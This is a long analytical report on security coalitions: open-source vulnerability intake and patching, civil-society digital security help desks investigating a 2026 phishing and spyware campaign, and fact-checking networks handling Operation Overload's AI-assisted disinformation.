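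In July, the US government announced Gold Eagle, which the White House described as a system to receive and patch flaws, with a clearinghouse for open-source software and the companies that run critical infrastructure. CISA, the Treasury and the Defense Department are due to take part. GitHub and Microsoft ran a pilot called MDASH that reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports.

Banks also formed OSERA, an alliance to share the cost of fixing the older versions of open-source software that they still run. It had produced some working fixes by the time it launched:

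| Effort | What it had delivered |
|---|---|
| Akrites | Thousands of reports received by August, about 30% of them duplicates; automated intake due in September |
| Athena | 40,000 findings |
| Gold Eagle | Clearinghouse still in preparation in early September |
| MDASH | 99 checked reports |
| OSERA | Fixes for four Java frameworks, with a trial at three banks |

Most of these numbers measure reports, not repairs. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which had not joined any of the coalitions, told Poireault that starting and promoting a project is much easier than disclosing flaws on a large scale. In their open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, the founders of Akrites set themselves the stricter test of how many systems have installed the patches.

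Merging duplicates will not be enough on its own. If 30 percent of OpenSSL's 70 monthly messages were duplicates, removing them would leave 49, still more than five times the old level. Validating reports can reduce the load much more. At one report a day and a 15 or 16 percent confirmation rate, a perfect filter would send curl about five vulnerabilities a month instead of 30 reports. But people outside a project may struggle to judge reports as its maintainers would. In November, Anthropic's scanner and curl's team assessed the same 45 findings, and their results differed on 40.

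### Who learns of a flaw first

In August, a thread on the oss-security mailing list about GNOME's new rules turned to Akrites. Albert Veli worried that Akrites would duplicate the distros list, a private channel where the organizations that package Linux for users get fixes early. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle replied that Akrites covers intake, validation, repair and disclosure, while the distros list is involved only in disclosure. Francis Perron, who directs Akrites' response team, agreed and promised to use existing channels.

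That answers the objection about the distros list, but the coalitions may still duplicate one another's work. Companies and foundations announced at least five in about two months, and even the Linux Foundation's *FINOS Announces Intent to Form OSERA* warns that separate efforts could fragment the work and lock users in. To address this, Robinson wants Athena, OSERA and a similar program from IBM and Red Hat to pass their findings to Akrites.

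Another concern is that large firms will learn about flaws before everyone else. Engineers on loan from Akrites' members will work on unfixed flaws, and OSERA first released its fixes through a repository that only members could use. The founders of Akrites reply that fixes go back to the original project, where anyone can get them. They also argue that critical infrastructure needs help to install patches quickly, because attackers can use AI to work out the flaw from the patch. But a small hospital that isn't a member faces the same danger.

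Early access is an established practice. curl told the distros list and its paying customers about the October flaw before the public release. The distros list limits secrecy to 14 days, partly because secrets are hard to keep for longer. Solar Designer's *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again* (2023) quotes a former member, Johannes Segitz, as saying that the limit led people to share information privately first and notify the list late. A strict rule can therefore lead people to give early access through channels that nobody oversees.

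A secret store of unfixed flaws would also be valuable to steal. The founders of Akrites call an undisclosed flaw in widely used software "in effect, a weapon". *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in August, before opening the system, the founders had experts from member companies try to break into it. They also argue that every additional holder of a secret makes a leak more likely. If 20 organizations each had a 1 percent chance of leaking a particular flaw, the chance that at least one would is about 18 percent. But a central store reduces the number of holders only if members stop keeping copies, and a break-in there could expose thousands of flaws at once.

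Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, argued that a flaw an AI model can find is not secret, so treating it as secret may only delay the fix. One person who replied went further and wanted finders to publish every flaw immediately, along with a proposed fix. Another wanted maintainers to have time to look for similar bugs before publication. A third argued that once the easy flaws are gone, finding the rest will take somebody who knows the project well.

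Akrites' duplicate reports suggest that Corbet is right about some flaws. If 300 of every 1,000 reports are repeats, the 1,000 reports describe 700 different flaws, and at most 300 of those had a second finder. At least 400 had only one finder among people who report what they find. Secrecy may therefore still allow time to fix more than half of the 700, though nobody knows how many of them attackers have found.

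curl has moved in Corbet's direction. Since October 26, 2026, it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub, and keeps only the more serious ones private. Over 90 percent of submissions in recent years have fallen below the threshold for private handling. Anyone can now help assess a report or check a fix, and can see what others have already reported. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit minor flaws, and adopted the policy because the maintainers could no longer cope.

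### Who does the fixing

Eli Schwartz, a developer with the Linux distribution Gentoo, made the angriest criticism in the August thread. In a message that Yves-Alexis Perez quoted, Schwartz complained that maintainers had gone 20 years without financial support and that the Linux Foundation now proposed to copy their projects and "fix it without you".

David Wheeler, who works for the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, replied that Akrites would take over only where a package had no active maintainer. Sebastian Pipping then asked what "active" meant and how many weeks without a fix would count as inactive. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel maintainer, pointed to a possible answer in a method published by Alpha-Omega, the Linux Foundation fund that is paying to start Akrites.

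The definition matters because an attacker has previously exploited complaints that a project was unmaintained. Jacob Bachmeyer pointed to xz, a compression tool, where such complaints helped someone using the name Jia Tan become a co-maintainer. Jia Tan then hid a backdoor in the software, which an engineer discovered in 2024. Bachmeyer did not object to companies maintaining their own patched copies, but he thought it hostile for Akrites to appoint itself the maintainer of last resort for everyone.

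Demi Marie Obenour was more sympathetic. Companies want a guarantee that flaws will be fixed in time, and one volunteer can't give it because it requires enough people to cover for one another. But Obenour warned that the number of patches may overwhelm even paid reviewers. Robinson hopes to produce dozens to hundreds of patches a day. If each took half an hour to review, 100 patches a day would take maintainers 50 hours.

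Perron promised that Akrites would have a patch ready before any disclosure and would try to involve maintainers early. Jan Schaumann thought these two promises might conflict, and wanted maintainers to help write the patch from the start. Schaumann also thought a fix was easier to write than a clear description and a working demonstration. According to Stenberg, AI has since made demonstrations much easier to produce, while curl's maintainers still have to write most of the fixes.

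Money would help, but little of it reaches the people who do this work. The Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects depend heavily on volunteers, took in $2.4 million. curl's gold sponsors give $1,000 a month each. Robinson recalled that after earlier scares, everyone got together, fixed the immediate problem and moved on. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) called for sustained investment after a series of flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

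Obenour would prefer to prevent whole classes of flaws by rewriting old software in languages that rule out common memory errors. Stenberg calculated that a rewrite would probably have avoided 14 of curl's 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 (17 percent) but would also have introduced new bugs. The high-severity flaw that brought forward the October release was probably one of the 14.

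## Security help desks for activists, journalists and charities

curl's maintainers can at least judge a report about their own code. An activist who gets a strange login alert usually can't tell what it means, and small charities and newsrooms rarely employ anybody who can. Several nonprofits do this work for them free of charge. Access Now, a digital rights organization, runs the Digital Security Helpline, which its director, Mohammed Al-Maskati, describes as the only global help desk open around the clock. It has 25 staff and answers in ten languages. In 2019 it became the first member of FIRST to focus on civil society, as Access Now announced at the time.

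The helpline also belongs to CiviCERT, an accredited response team for civil society. Access Now's *Digital Security Helpline* describes CiviCERT as an initiative of the Rapid Response Network, in which nonprofits, internet companies and individuals donate time and resources. Members share tools and pass requests to whoever is best placed to help.

Two research labs do much of the work on spyware. Amnesty International's Security Lab has published internal documents from NSO Group, the maker of the spyware Pegasus, so that other investigators can use them (Amnesty International, *Inside Pegasus*, 2026). Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto worked with Access Now to investigate Pegasus attacks on people including a Russian journalist and a Belarusian activist in Lithuania. Access Now's team noticed that the same Apple IDs appeared in several of the attacks, which no one could have seen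 by examining only one of the phones. Citizen Lab believes that each ID belongs to a single Pegasus operator, so a shared ID suggests that one operator attacked several people.

### From the first email to a warning

Suppose a journalist contacts Access Now's helpline for the first time because they think someone has broken into an email account. Access Now's *How to report an incident* advises leaving sensitive details out of the first message and notes that even asking for help can be risky in some countries. The ticketing system numbers the request and alerts the staff on shift in Manila, Tunis or San José, Costa Rica. If nobody has answered within 60 minutes, shift leaders get a message, according to Access Now's *Acknowledging report*. The helpline promises a reply within two hours, though this is a target rather than a measured average.

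Staff then set up a secure channel and verify the journalist's identity. Access Now's *First reply*, a template for answering new clients, asks the client for at least two people who can vouch for them. The helpline gives its trusted contacts the journalist's name, email address and organization, but not the reason for the request. Al-Maskati told Kriesel in *Digital security for dangerous times* that some people approach the helpline to get into accounts that don't belong to them. Someone could pose as the journalist, for example, and ask for help "recovering" the account.

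These checks should hold up better against AI than the COVID-19 coalition's check of social media profiles, because an attacker can't easily use a language model to invent a colleague whom the helpline already trusts. An attacker who has taken over such a colleague's account may still get through. The checks also take time and are hard to pass for people without trusted connections. Access Now therefore encourages groups to set up a secure channel before they have an emergency.

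Access Now's *Computer Security Events and Incidents Definition* sets out a checklist for triage. Staff consider whether the person belongs to civil society and is non-violent, whether the helpline offers the service, how risky the case is for the person and for Access Now, and whether Access Now can afford it. If they accept the case, they may secure the person's account, examine any phishing message and check the device for malware. They may also refer the person to a help desk that knows the country or language better. When traces of the attack match another case, staff can investigate further and warn others.

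Access Now's Digital Security Helpline received 3,709 requests in 2023, or about ten a day, and 82 percent of them concerned incidents already under way. *Visualizing the Digital Security Helpline's recent impact* (Access Now, 2024) reports that the helpline received 10,000 requests from 2014 to 2021 and "more than double that number" in the following three years. More than 20,000 requests in three years would be hard to reconcile with 3,709 in 2023, so the phrase may mean that the running total had passed 20,000. In Pakistan, a single national help desk recorded 3,012 incidents in 2025, according to the Digital Rights Foundation's *Digital Security Helpline 2025*.

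The worst surge came during protests and an internet shutdown in a country that Al-Maskati declined to name. People there wrote a template message and urged one another to send it. Requests reached 50,000, more than 13 years' worth at the 2023 rate, even though no adversary was trying to flood the helpline. At only ten minutes per person, vetting everyone would have taken all 25 staff about 42 eight-hour days. The helpline filtered the requests and asked regional groups to help with vetting, but it could not support everyone.

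### Three cases, one campaign

On April 8, 2026, three organizations published linked reports on a hacking campaign against journalists and government critics in the Middle East. Access Now's helpline had investigated attacks on two Egyptians. One, Mostafa Al-A'sar, is a journalist who spent nearly four years in prison and now lives in exile. The other, Ahmed Eltantawy, is a former newspaper editor and member of parliament who tried to run for president in 2023 and later went to prison. SMEX, a digital rights group in Lebanon, had investigated an attack on a Lebanese journalist who wishes to remain anonymous. Lookout, a mobile security company, analyzed the malware.

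| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2022 or earlier | The campaign begins, by Lookout's estimate |
| October 2023 to January 2024 | Attackers send phishing messages to Al-A'sar and Eltantawy |
| August 2024 | Date of the oldest spyware sample that Lookout obtained |
| May 19, 2025 | Attackers take over the Lebanese journalist's Apple account |
| May 21 and 22, 2025 | They try again twice through WhatsApp and fail |
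| May 25, 2025 | The journalist contacts SMEX |
| August 2025 | Access Now asks Lookout for help |
| April 8, 2026 | The three groups publish their findings |

The attackers posed as Apple support staff and as people offering work or video calls. Al-A'sar entered a password on a fake Apple page, then saw an alert about a login from Egypt, stopped and asked for help. In CyberScoop's *Hack-for-hire spyware campaign targets journalists in Middle East, North Africa*, Al-A'sar describes a suspicious link from someone who had been discussing a job, which may have been a separate attempt. Access Now concluded that the attackers never got into either Egyptian's accounts. Lookout refers to a "compromised account" with a login from Egypt, which doesn't quite match Access Now's conclusion.

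The attack on the Lebanese journalist succeeded. The fake page passed on the password and two-factor code as the victim typed them, and the attackers could take over an account within about 30 seconds of receiving the password. They then connected their own device to the journalist's account. SMEX acknowledges that little evidence of the attack remained because the journalist contacted it six days later. It gathered more evidence from the failed attempts that followed, recording how the fake page sent off a complete set of login details.

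Each group had evidence the others lacked. Access Now had the messages, and the web addresses in them led it to Android spyware on the same infrastructure. When it compared findings with SMEX, some of the infrastructure matched. Access Now and Lookout then separately mapped the network and found hundreds of domains, many of them reusing the same distinctive prefixes.

The link to a known group depended on work that strangers had already published. Maltrail, an open-source project that lists malicious domains, attributed one of the spyware domains to BITTER, a spying group with suspected ties to the Indian government. It cited a social media post by a researcher whose search had connected the domain to Android spyware from 2022, which Meta had attributed to BITTER. Lookout's *Beyond BITTER* (2026) compared the old and new spyware and found that both used numbered commands and had components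 with similar names.

Similar names and numbered commands are weak evidence on their own, and Lookout has only moderate confidence in the link. BITTER was not known to target civil society in the region, so Lookout thinks somebody probably hired it, or hired a company that shares staff or tools with it. Access Now does not name a client but notes that Egypt has bought spyware before. Phishing is often cheaper than spyware. Citizen Lab found that someone used Predator, a commercial spyware program, against Eltantawy's phone until September 2023, weeks before the phishing began.

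Lookout dates the start of the campaign to more than three years before the public warning. The warning came more than ten months after the Lebanese journalist asked for help and about eight months after Lookout joined. Lookout's newest spyware sample is from March 15, 2026, so the attackers were apparently still active. Some of the delay probably came from working out who was behind the attacks, which defenders don't need to know to block a domain. The groups may have warned people privately in the meantime.

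Nobody has shown that this campaign used AI. Access Now and Lookout describe attackers who patiently used fake profiles and look-alike websites, methods that predate language models.

### What help desks know about AI-written phishing

Help-desk figures don't yet show how much of the phishing against civil society is written by AI. The Digital Rights Foundation lists AI-generated manipulation and impersonation among the harms behind its 3,012 reports in 2025, but that total also covers harassment, intimate images shared without consent, and other incidents. Wentworth wrote in July 2026 that AI makes fraud and impersonation "more convincing than ever", but gave no number.

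It is hard to tell from case files whether an attacker used AI. An investigator can match a web address or a piece of code to an earlier attack, but a polite message in good Arabic looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it. Clumsy phrasing used to be a useful warning sign, but help desks can now infer very little from its absence.

AI's larger effect may be on the number of people attackers can target. The hackers in the 2026 case spent time building a relationship with each victim. Suppose each conversation takes an attacker five hours, so they can reach 20 people in 100 hours. If an AI model wrote the messages and the attacker spent only 15 minutes supervising each conversation, they could reach 400 people in the same time. If one target in ten asked for help, the helpline would get 40 requests from this attacker instead of two. At its 2023 rate, the helpline would normally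 receive 40 requests in about four days. The assumptions about the attacker's time and the share of targets asking for help are invented, but they illustrate how AI could increase a help desk's workload even if the messages become no more persuasive.

The most useful advice works no matter how convincing a message is. Access Now recommends security keys or passkeys over typed codes. A fake page can collect a typed code and pass it on within seconds, as one did in Lebanon. A security key responds only to the website where its owner registered it. Access Now also tells people to confirm a message with its supposed sender through another service, and to open a company's website themselves instead of following a link.

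A security key doesn't prevent every attack in the campaign. The attackers showed some victims a QR code that would have linked the attacker's device to the victim's Signal account, and showed others a page offering a fake messaging app. Access Now has also documented attackers who ask for permission to connect an app to a Google account. The permission page can be genuine, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a password or login code. People at high risk can turn on stricter modes such as Google's Advanced Protection or Apple's Lockdown Mode.

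The helpline does not use AI on its cases. Al-Maskati said it had recently written an internal policy that lets staff use AI for tasks such as summarizing a public article, but not for translating or analyzing a client's message. If a message arrives in a language nobody on the team speaks, staff ask whether the client speaks another, or they refer the case to a local group. This is slower than machine translation, but clients may be describing sources or planned protests, and Al-Maskati doubts they would trust the helpline if it sent those details to an AI service.

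### Fewer desks and a deadline

Referral became harder in 2025, when the US government cut foreign aid. Access Now's *How U.S. funding cuts expose civil society to digital attacks* warned in April that some help desks were closing and others were losing staff. Al-Maskati later counted at least six that had disappeared. Some of their former staff asked Access Now to take over open cases.

Cuts to US government funding affected Access Now even though it takes none of that money, because other funders spread their grants more thinly to fill the gap. It froze hiring while requests rose. When a help desk is near its limit, a few more requests can make delays much longer. The desk would normally pass cases on, but there are now fewer places to send them.

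Many charities also laid off IT and security staff first and canceled email protection, private network connections and hosting. The helpline now supplies some of these services. Al-Maskati doesn't want it to become everybody's IT department, which he estimated would take at least 3,000 people.

In 2026 more than 40 people, many of them charity leaders, signed the International Civil Society Centre's *An Open Letter from Civil Society Leaders*. They argued that AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos had opened a "Mythos Window" of 6 to 12 months in which defenders could prepare before attackers got similar tools. They wanted donors to pay for security as a core cost, train staff, build shared defenses, and include charities in the networks where companies and governments exchange warnings.

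The letter gives no argument for its figure of 6 to 12 months and no starting date. Counted from April 2026, when Anthropic announced the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, the window would close between October 2026 and April 2027. The deadline also doesn't match the attacks that help desks describe very well. Mythos is known for finding flaws in software, while the hackers in the Egyptian and Lebanese cases mostly exploited trust. Finding flaws faster would not have protected the Lebanese journalist's Apple account. Charities do run vulnerable software, though, so a deadline may still make sense for patching.

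The letter recommends the Common Good Cyber Fund, which opened its first general call for applications on June 23, 2026. The fund is part of an Internet Society initiative worth over $40 million, though Wentworth does not say how much of that goes to the fund. Its 2025 pilot grants went to organizations including Shadowserver, which started the Conficker mailing list, and Protect.ngo, formerly the CyberPeace Institute. Protect.ngo has matched 1,791 expert volunteers with nonprofits since 2021. Its chief executive also signed the letter, so one signatory leads an organization that the fund supports.

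For comparison, Al-Maskati estimated that the community lost $2 billion in US money. Most of that probably paid for things other than security, so the fund doesn't have to replace all of it, but the gap between the two amounts explains why even a desk that never took US money is short of money.

The CyberPeace Institute also helped create the European Democracy Resilience Network, a pilot that ran from August 2025 to January 2026 with more than 30 civil society organizations. It was meant for groups that face hacking and disinformation at the same time, with plans for a shared alert system and referrals to legal and forensic help. The pilot produced a blueprint and a dashboard concept, and building even a basic working version would require more funding. EU DisinfoLab, a co-founder, nevertheless calls the model "proven" and "field-tested".

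### Does one warning protect hundreds?

The letter argues for shared defenses because when one organization identifies a threat, "hundreds of others should benefit". The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition is the best available test of this idea, because it had over 4,000 members and gave its blocklist away. By May 2020, it reported downloads of the list from more than 60,000 internet addresses.

Bouwman and colleagues collected the list throughout the spring, eventually every five minutes, and compared it with what other defenders did about the same domains. They checked registration records to see when a registry or seller had disabled a domain, and tracked Google Safe Browsing, which warns users of major browsers about dangerous sites. If a registry, a seller or Google had acted before the coalition listed a domain, the listing added little.

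| Result, to July 1, 2020 | All listed domains | Domains with a pandemic-related keyword |
|---|---|---|
| Number on the list | 46,832 | 1,229 |
| Another defense acted first | 58.4% | 25.1% |
| Other defenses acted later or never | 41.6% | 74.9% |
| Approximate number in that last group | 19,500 | 920 |

The coalition was most useful on its original subject, the pandemic. Google flagged about a quarter of the pandemic-related domains on the coalition's list, compared with 61 percent of the whole list. But pandemic-related domains made up only 2.6 percent of the list, fewer than those containing the word "whatsapp". Their share had been as high as 73 percent, on a much shorter list, before the organizers introduced their automatic filter in April.

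The 19,500 domains are an upper limit on the extra protection. When the researchers visited 250 sites within four hours of their being listed, 71 percent were unavailable, and blocking an unavailable site protects people only if it comes back. The study also could not count how many people the list kept from visiting working sites. However, members met people through the coalition whom they could call later, and the researchers deliberately did not measure private conversations.

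The coalition was better at making commercial data free than at spreading its members' discoveries. Only 1.23 percent of the listed domains, about 580, came through the members' sharing group. Security companies such as Microsoft and Symantec supplied most of the rest. Bouwman and colleagues suspect that openness itself discouraged some members from sharing, since they may not have wanted to give sensitive findings to thousands of strangers.

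The coalition's filter would be even worse for the people help desks serve, because a fake Apple page sent to three journalists might never reach 10 commercial scanners. CiviCERT's members can act on such a domain sooner because they know who reported it, although their warning reaches far fewer people at first.

The April 2026 campaign supports the letter's idea in one respect. The attackers created new web addresses for particular victims but often kept the underlying domains for months. A help desk that shares only the exact address therefore protects almost nobody else, while blocking the whole domain could protect the next target.

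Many charities no longer employ anyone who can load a list of domains into a firewall to block them. They can instead use Quad9, a free service that looks up web addresses and refuses to connect users to dangerous ones. Before Quad9 adopted the coalition's list in May 2020, it blocked as few as 30 percent of the listed domains. Afterwards it blocked nearly all of them, and its users didn't have to do anything.

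## Fact-checking coalitions and campaigns built to exhaust them

Fact-checkers have a harder job than Quad9, which can protect its users from a dangerous website without persuading them of anything. They publish what they find and hope it reaches the people who saw the original claim or image. Most have no power over the platforms where false posts spread, and checking a fake usually takes far longer than making one. Before elections, many fact-checkers share the work in coalitions. Since 2023, a pro-Russian campaign known as Operation Overload has targeted fact-checkers by sending them its own fakes and asking whether they are real.

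### How a coalition shares the work

Suppose a video appears three days before an election and seems to show an official tearing up ballots. A voter forwards it to the coalition's tip line, often a WhatsApp number. Software compares the video with a shared database of claims members have already checked and, if it finds a match, sends the voter the existing answer. If the video is new, an editor adds it to the database and one newsroom takes it on, so the others don't duplicate the work. That newsroom looks for the original footage while a member near the polling station phones its staff. After a second newsroom reviews the evidence, the members publish the finding together, each to its own audience.

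One sound check of a claim can serve everybody, which makes fact-checking what Hirshleifer called a "best-shot" task. Without a shared list of claims to check, ten newsrooms may check the same famous fake while nobody checks an obscure one. Having a second newsroom review each check catches mistakes and makes the verdict harder to dismiss as one editor's politics, but it can delay publication by hours while the claim is spreading fastest. When newsrooms publish a check jointly, any mistake that gets through appears everywhere at once.

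#FactsFirstPH, which formed for the 2022 presidential election in the Philippines, brought together more than 100 groups and gave them different jobs. Newsrooms checked claims, and civic groups and churches passed the results to their own followers. Researchers studied how falsehoods spread, while lawyers looked for ways to hold the people behind them to account.

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a permanent EU-funded network, links 55 fact-checking organizations, and its national hubs follow politics in their own countries. Hungary's hub monitored false claims before the parliamentary election of April 12, 2026, and EDMO (2026) reported on them alongside false claims about the war with Iran. Other coalitions form around one adversary. Maldita.es's *The Epstein files, the Iran war, or the Greenland crisis* covers three months in which 11 fact-checking organizations jointly monitored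 Russian disinformation across ten countries, from Ukraine to Argentina.

### Twenty inboxes, one campaign

Operation Overload's emails had begun arriving by August 2023. The senders posed as concerned citizens, used subject lines such as "Please check", and linked to posts on Telegram or X. Jordi Ilić of the Croatian outlet Faktograf recalled in SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE* that the first few seemed to be legitimate inquiries.

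In January 2024, Antibot4Navalny, a group of Russian activists, worked with the news agency AFP to expose accounts on X that were asking journalists to verify anti-Ukrainian stories. CheckFirst, a Finnish software company, was tracking the same stories on Telegram and learned that fact-checkers were also getting emails about them. CheckFirst and Reset Tech, a London nonprofit, asked the recipients to share the emails, and EU DisinfoLab coordinated the effort. *Operation Overload* (Atanasova, Lesplingart et al., 2024) analyzed 221 emails collected from 20 organizations.

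Most of the organizations had received identical messages, which no organization could have discovered from its own inbox alone. The senders' Gmail addresses tended to combine a first name, a surname and a number. Messages arrived Monday to Friday and stopped for Western public holidays. On February 29, 2024, the German outlet CORRECTIV received a message written partly in Russian. The same day, it and three other organizations received the same content in English from another address.

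That month a CORRECTIV journalist also replied to one of the senders with an assessment of the claims. The sender thanked CORRECTIV and asked whether its work could "be seen by as many people as possible". Together with the identical emails, this reply suggests that the campaign wanted publicity even from a debunking, though a worried citizen might ask the same thing.

The fakes included videos carrying the stolen logos of news organizations, screenshots of invented articles, and photos of graffiti mocking Ukraine's president. A forensic analysis of 53 graffiti photos found signs of forgery in 42, though the signs were weak in ten of them. The operators often used one fake to support another. For example, they might put a doctored graffiti photo in a fake newspaper article, so a fact-checker had to debunk both to refute one story.

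The campaign's accounts on X had contacted more than 800 organizations. CheckFirst's September 2024 update, *Operation Overload*, put the campaign's email list at nearly 250 and traced some emails to a home internet address in Russia. Researchers suspect a link to the Social Design Agency, a Russian company that runs influence campaigns for the Kremlin, but the public evidence is circumstantial.

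### More fakes, and a puzzle about the emails

The campaign grew after researchers exposed it. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* summarizes the third report by CheckFirst and Reset Tech, published in June 2025. Gilbert's WIRED article, *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, gives more of the report's numbers. *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Smirnova and Meyer, 2026) counts the campaign's 2026 videos about state and local elections in Germany.

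| Period | Emails | Different fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 to mid-2024 | 221 collected from 20 organizations | 230 |
| January to September 2024 | about 71,000 sent to nearly 250 organizations | not given |
| September 2024 to May 2025 | over 700 collected; up to 170,000 sent to more than 240 recipients | 587 |
| June 30 to August 28, 2026 | not given | 141 videos on the German elections alone |

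The figure of 170,000 emails is probably an upper estimate. Multiplying 700 different emails by 240 recipients gives 168,000, so the researchers may have assumed that every recipient got every email. If so, each received around four per working day. That would burden a three-person fact-checking group more than a large newsroom, where it would be a nuisance.

The campaign produced about 19 fakes a month in the first year and about 70 a month in the later period. The researchers attribute the increase to free AI tools and found that most of the later fakes used them. In one video, the operators took footage of Isabelle Bourdon, a researcher at the University of Montpellier, discussing a science prize, and added a cloned voice so that she seemed to urge Germans to riot and vote for the far-right AfD party.

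AI may not explain the whole increase. By 2025 the researchers knew which channels to watch, so they would have found more fakes even if the campaign had not produced more. The operators could also work without AI. A forensics expert thought a designer had probably drawn the early graffiti in ordinary graphics software, and even in 2025 the researchers found that the emails' text was not AI-generated.

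Almost every fake fails, so a campaign that makes more of them has more chances to succeed. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that tracks extremism and disinformation, identified 135 fakes from early 2025. One of them, a video falsely claiming that the US aid agency USAID had paid for celebrities' trips to Ukraine, reached millions of people. At that rate, a campaign would have a hit about every seven months if it made 19 fakes a month, and about every two months if it made 70. A single success is a weak basis for a rate, but ISD's Joseph Bodnar also argued that one successful video in 100 would be enough for the campaign.

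The German figures suggest that output has kept rising. The 141 videos amount to about 70 a month on one country's elections, compared with about 43 a month on all subjects in the 2024–2025 period, though the two counts come from different researchers. The German videos made false accusations against 53 politicians, including claims of murder, corruption and addiction.

### Learning to ignore it

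Sharing the emails helped most by letting recipients recognize the next one. Spending ten minutes on each of 170,000 emails would have taken recipients about 28,000 hours in total, compared with about 470 if they had recognized and deleted each one in ten seconds. Vesna Radojević of the Serbian outlet Raskrikavanje told SEE Check that warnings had spread through the fact-checking community very quickly. Darvin Murić of Raskrinkavanje in Montenegro still resented the wasted clicks but said the emails had not disrupted the newsroom.

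These accounts come from people in a well-connected network. Ilić worried about journalists outside it who might not realize that anyone was manipulating them. Radojević also pointed out that recipients who get used to harmless links over several months may eventually click one that installs spyware.

Fact-checkers depended on the platforms to remove the fakes they recognized. ISD's *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) examined posts from the second quarter of 2025 and found that X had removed 73 percent of the sample, up from 20 percent in the previous quarter, while TikTok and Bluesky had removed over 90 percent. ISD could not tell whether the platforms were trying harder or the campaign's bots had become easier for automatic filters to catch. CheckFirst's June report still criticized X, but it covered the months up to May, including the period when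 X was removing little.

The campaign continued after the removals. *Noise Without Effect* (Marinier and Châtelet, 2026) describes emails that arrived in April and May 2026, before Armenia's parliamentary election on June 7. One carried a fake cover of the French magazine *La Tribune* that ridiculed the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. CheckFirst now tracks the emails and connected accounts on a dashboard, so it no longer has to gather old messages from 20 organizations to see what the campaign is doing. Pashinyan's re-election doesn't by itself show that the campaign had no effect.

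### Whether to publish a debunk

Atanasova and colleagues took about 50 of the early fakes and found 250 articles about them by fact-checkers and news outlets, an average of five each. Some articles reported on another outlet's fact-check and others served readers in different languages, so newsrooms did not repeat the whole investigation five times. Still, the researchers saw a clear tendency to duplicate work, with dozens of articles about some fakes.

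Posts of one fake, whose spread was charted in detail, peaked as the fact-checks appeared and then stopped. A few more followed weeks later, perhaps to prompt another round of fact-checks. The fact-checks gave the fake publicity, which may have been what the operators wanted.

How much a debunk spreads a fake depends on how many people have already seen the fake. Suppose 50,000 people in a country of ten million read a fact-check, and those who had seen the fake were no more likely than anyone else to read it. If 1,000 people had seen the fake, only about five of them would read the fact-check, and the rest of its readers would be hearing of the fake for the first time. If two million people had seen the fake, about 10,000 of them would read the fact-check.

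ISD therefore recommends publicizing Operation Overload only if real users start engaging with it, its tactics change, or a large dataset reveals patterns that would help people detect it. CheckFirst is more willing to publish but wants journalists to explain the whole campaign whenever they report on one of its fakes. A coalition can follow both recommendations by recording every fake in its private database and publishing only those that have spread.

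Corrections are probably less likely to mislead readers than many fact-checkers fear. In *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020) ran three experiments in which some people learned of a false claim only from its correction. A week later, those people did not rely on the claim more than people who had never heard of it. This is good evidence that a clear correction seldom misleads its readers. But fact-checkers still lose the hours they spend on corrections, and the operators can still show the coverage to whoever pays them.

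### How much of the fakery is AI

Published counts of AI fakes seem to contradict one another, mainly because they measure different things. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body, found 215 cases of AI use across 50 countries that held national elections in 2024, or about four per country. In about a quarter of these cases, candidates or parties used AI for themselves, which can be harmless, though people often describe all 215 as deepfakes. The panel relied on publicly known cases and could count a whole campaign as one.

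Most of Operation Overload's 587 fakes from September 2024 to May 2025 (at least 294) used AI. That one campaign produced more AI fakes than the panel's total for a year of elections. Both numbers can be right because the panel counted known incidents, while CheckFirst counted individual images and videos.

EDMO's monthly figure is the share of its members' fact-checking articles that deal with AI-generated content. If five members debunk the same AI video, it counts five times, and a fake that nobody checks doesn't count at all. The share can rise because there are more AI fakes, because fact-checkers find them more interesting, or because a war produces many dramatic videos at once. It is a good measure of how AI affects fact-checkers' workload, but not of the share of all false content that AI produced.

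Comparisons over time also became harder in July 2026, when EDMO switched, after 60 monthly briefs, to a new series that covers more countries outside the EU (EDMO, *FIFA World Cup 2026*, 2026). A later change in the AI share may partly reflect the added countries.

Debunk.org, a Lithuanian group that received 339 of Operation Overload's emails, reports in *AI-powered propaganda* that over half of the images and videos were "altered or AI-generated", a category that includes edits made without AI. Detection is also getting harder. The developer of Flux, an image generator that the campaign apparently used, told WIRED that it adds hidden data identifying AI images, but Atanasova found none in the fakes the researchers reviewed. At a conference in June 2026, Adrianus Warmenhoven, an adviser to the security company NordVPN, said that AI fakes may already be undetectable, in which case all these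 counts are too low.

The Armenian election shows that a campaign can publish many articles with little variety. Marinier and Châtelet found 56 fake news sites belonging to Storm-1516, a separate Russian campaign. The sites published 37,370 articles, but 94.9 percent were duplicates, leaving about 1,900 different ones. Some still contained an AI model's remarks about its instructions, and nine sites together published 109 copies of a message saying that a text could not be rewritten. On TikTok, most of the accounts that came up first in searches for Pashinyan's name used AI-generated videos, although the videos did not necessarily get more views.

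### What fact-checks change

Fact-checks correct false beliefs, at least for a while. Porter and Wood (2021), in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, ran experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Fact-checks reduced belief in false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, while seeing the false claims had raised it by less than 0.07. Most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

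In *The ephemeral effects of fact-checks on COVID-19 misperceptions*, Carey and colleagues (2022) surveyed the same people repeatedly in the United States, Britain and Canada. Fact-checks reduced false beliefs about the virus, but the improvement had disappeared by later surveys, even among people who had seen fact-checks more than once. The constant flow of other messages about COVID-19 may have drowned out the corrections. An election claim that matters for only a week may not need a correction that lasts for months.

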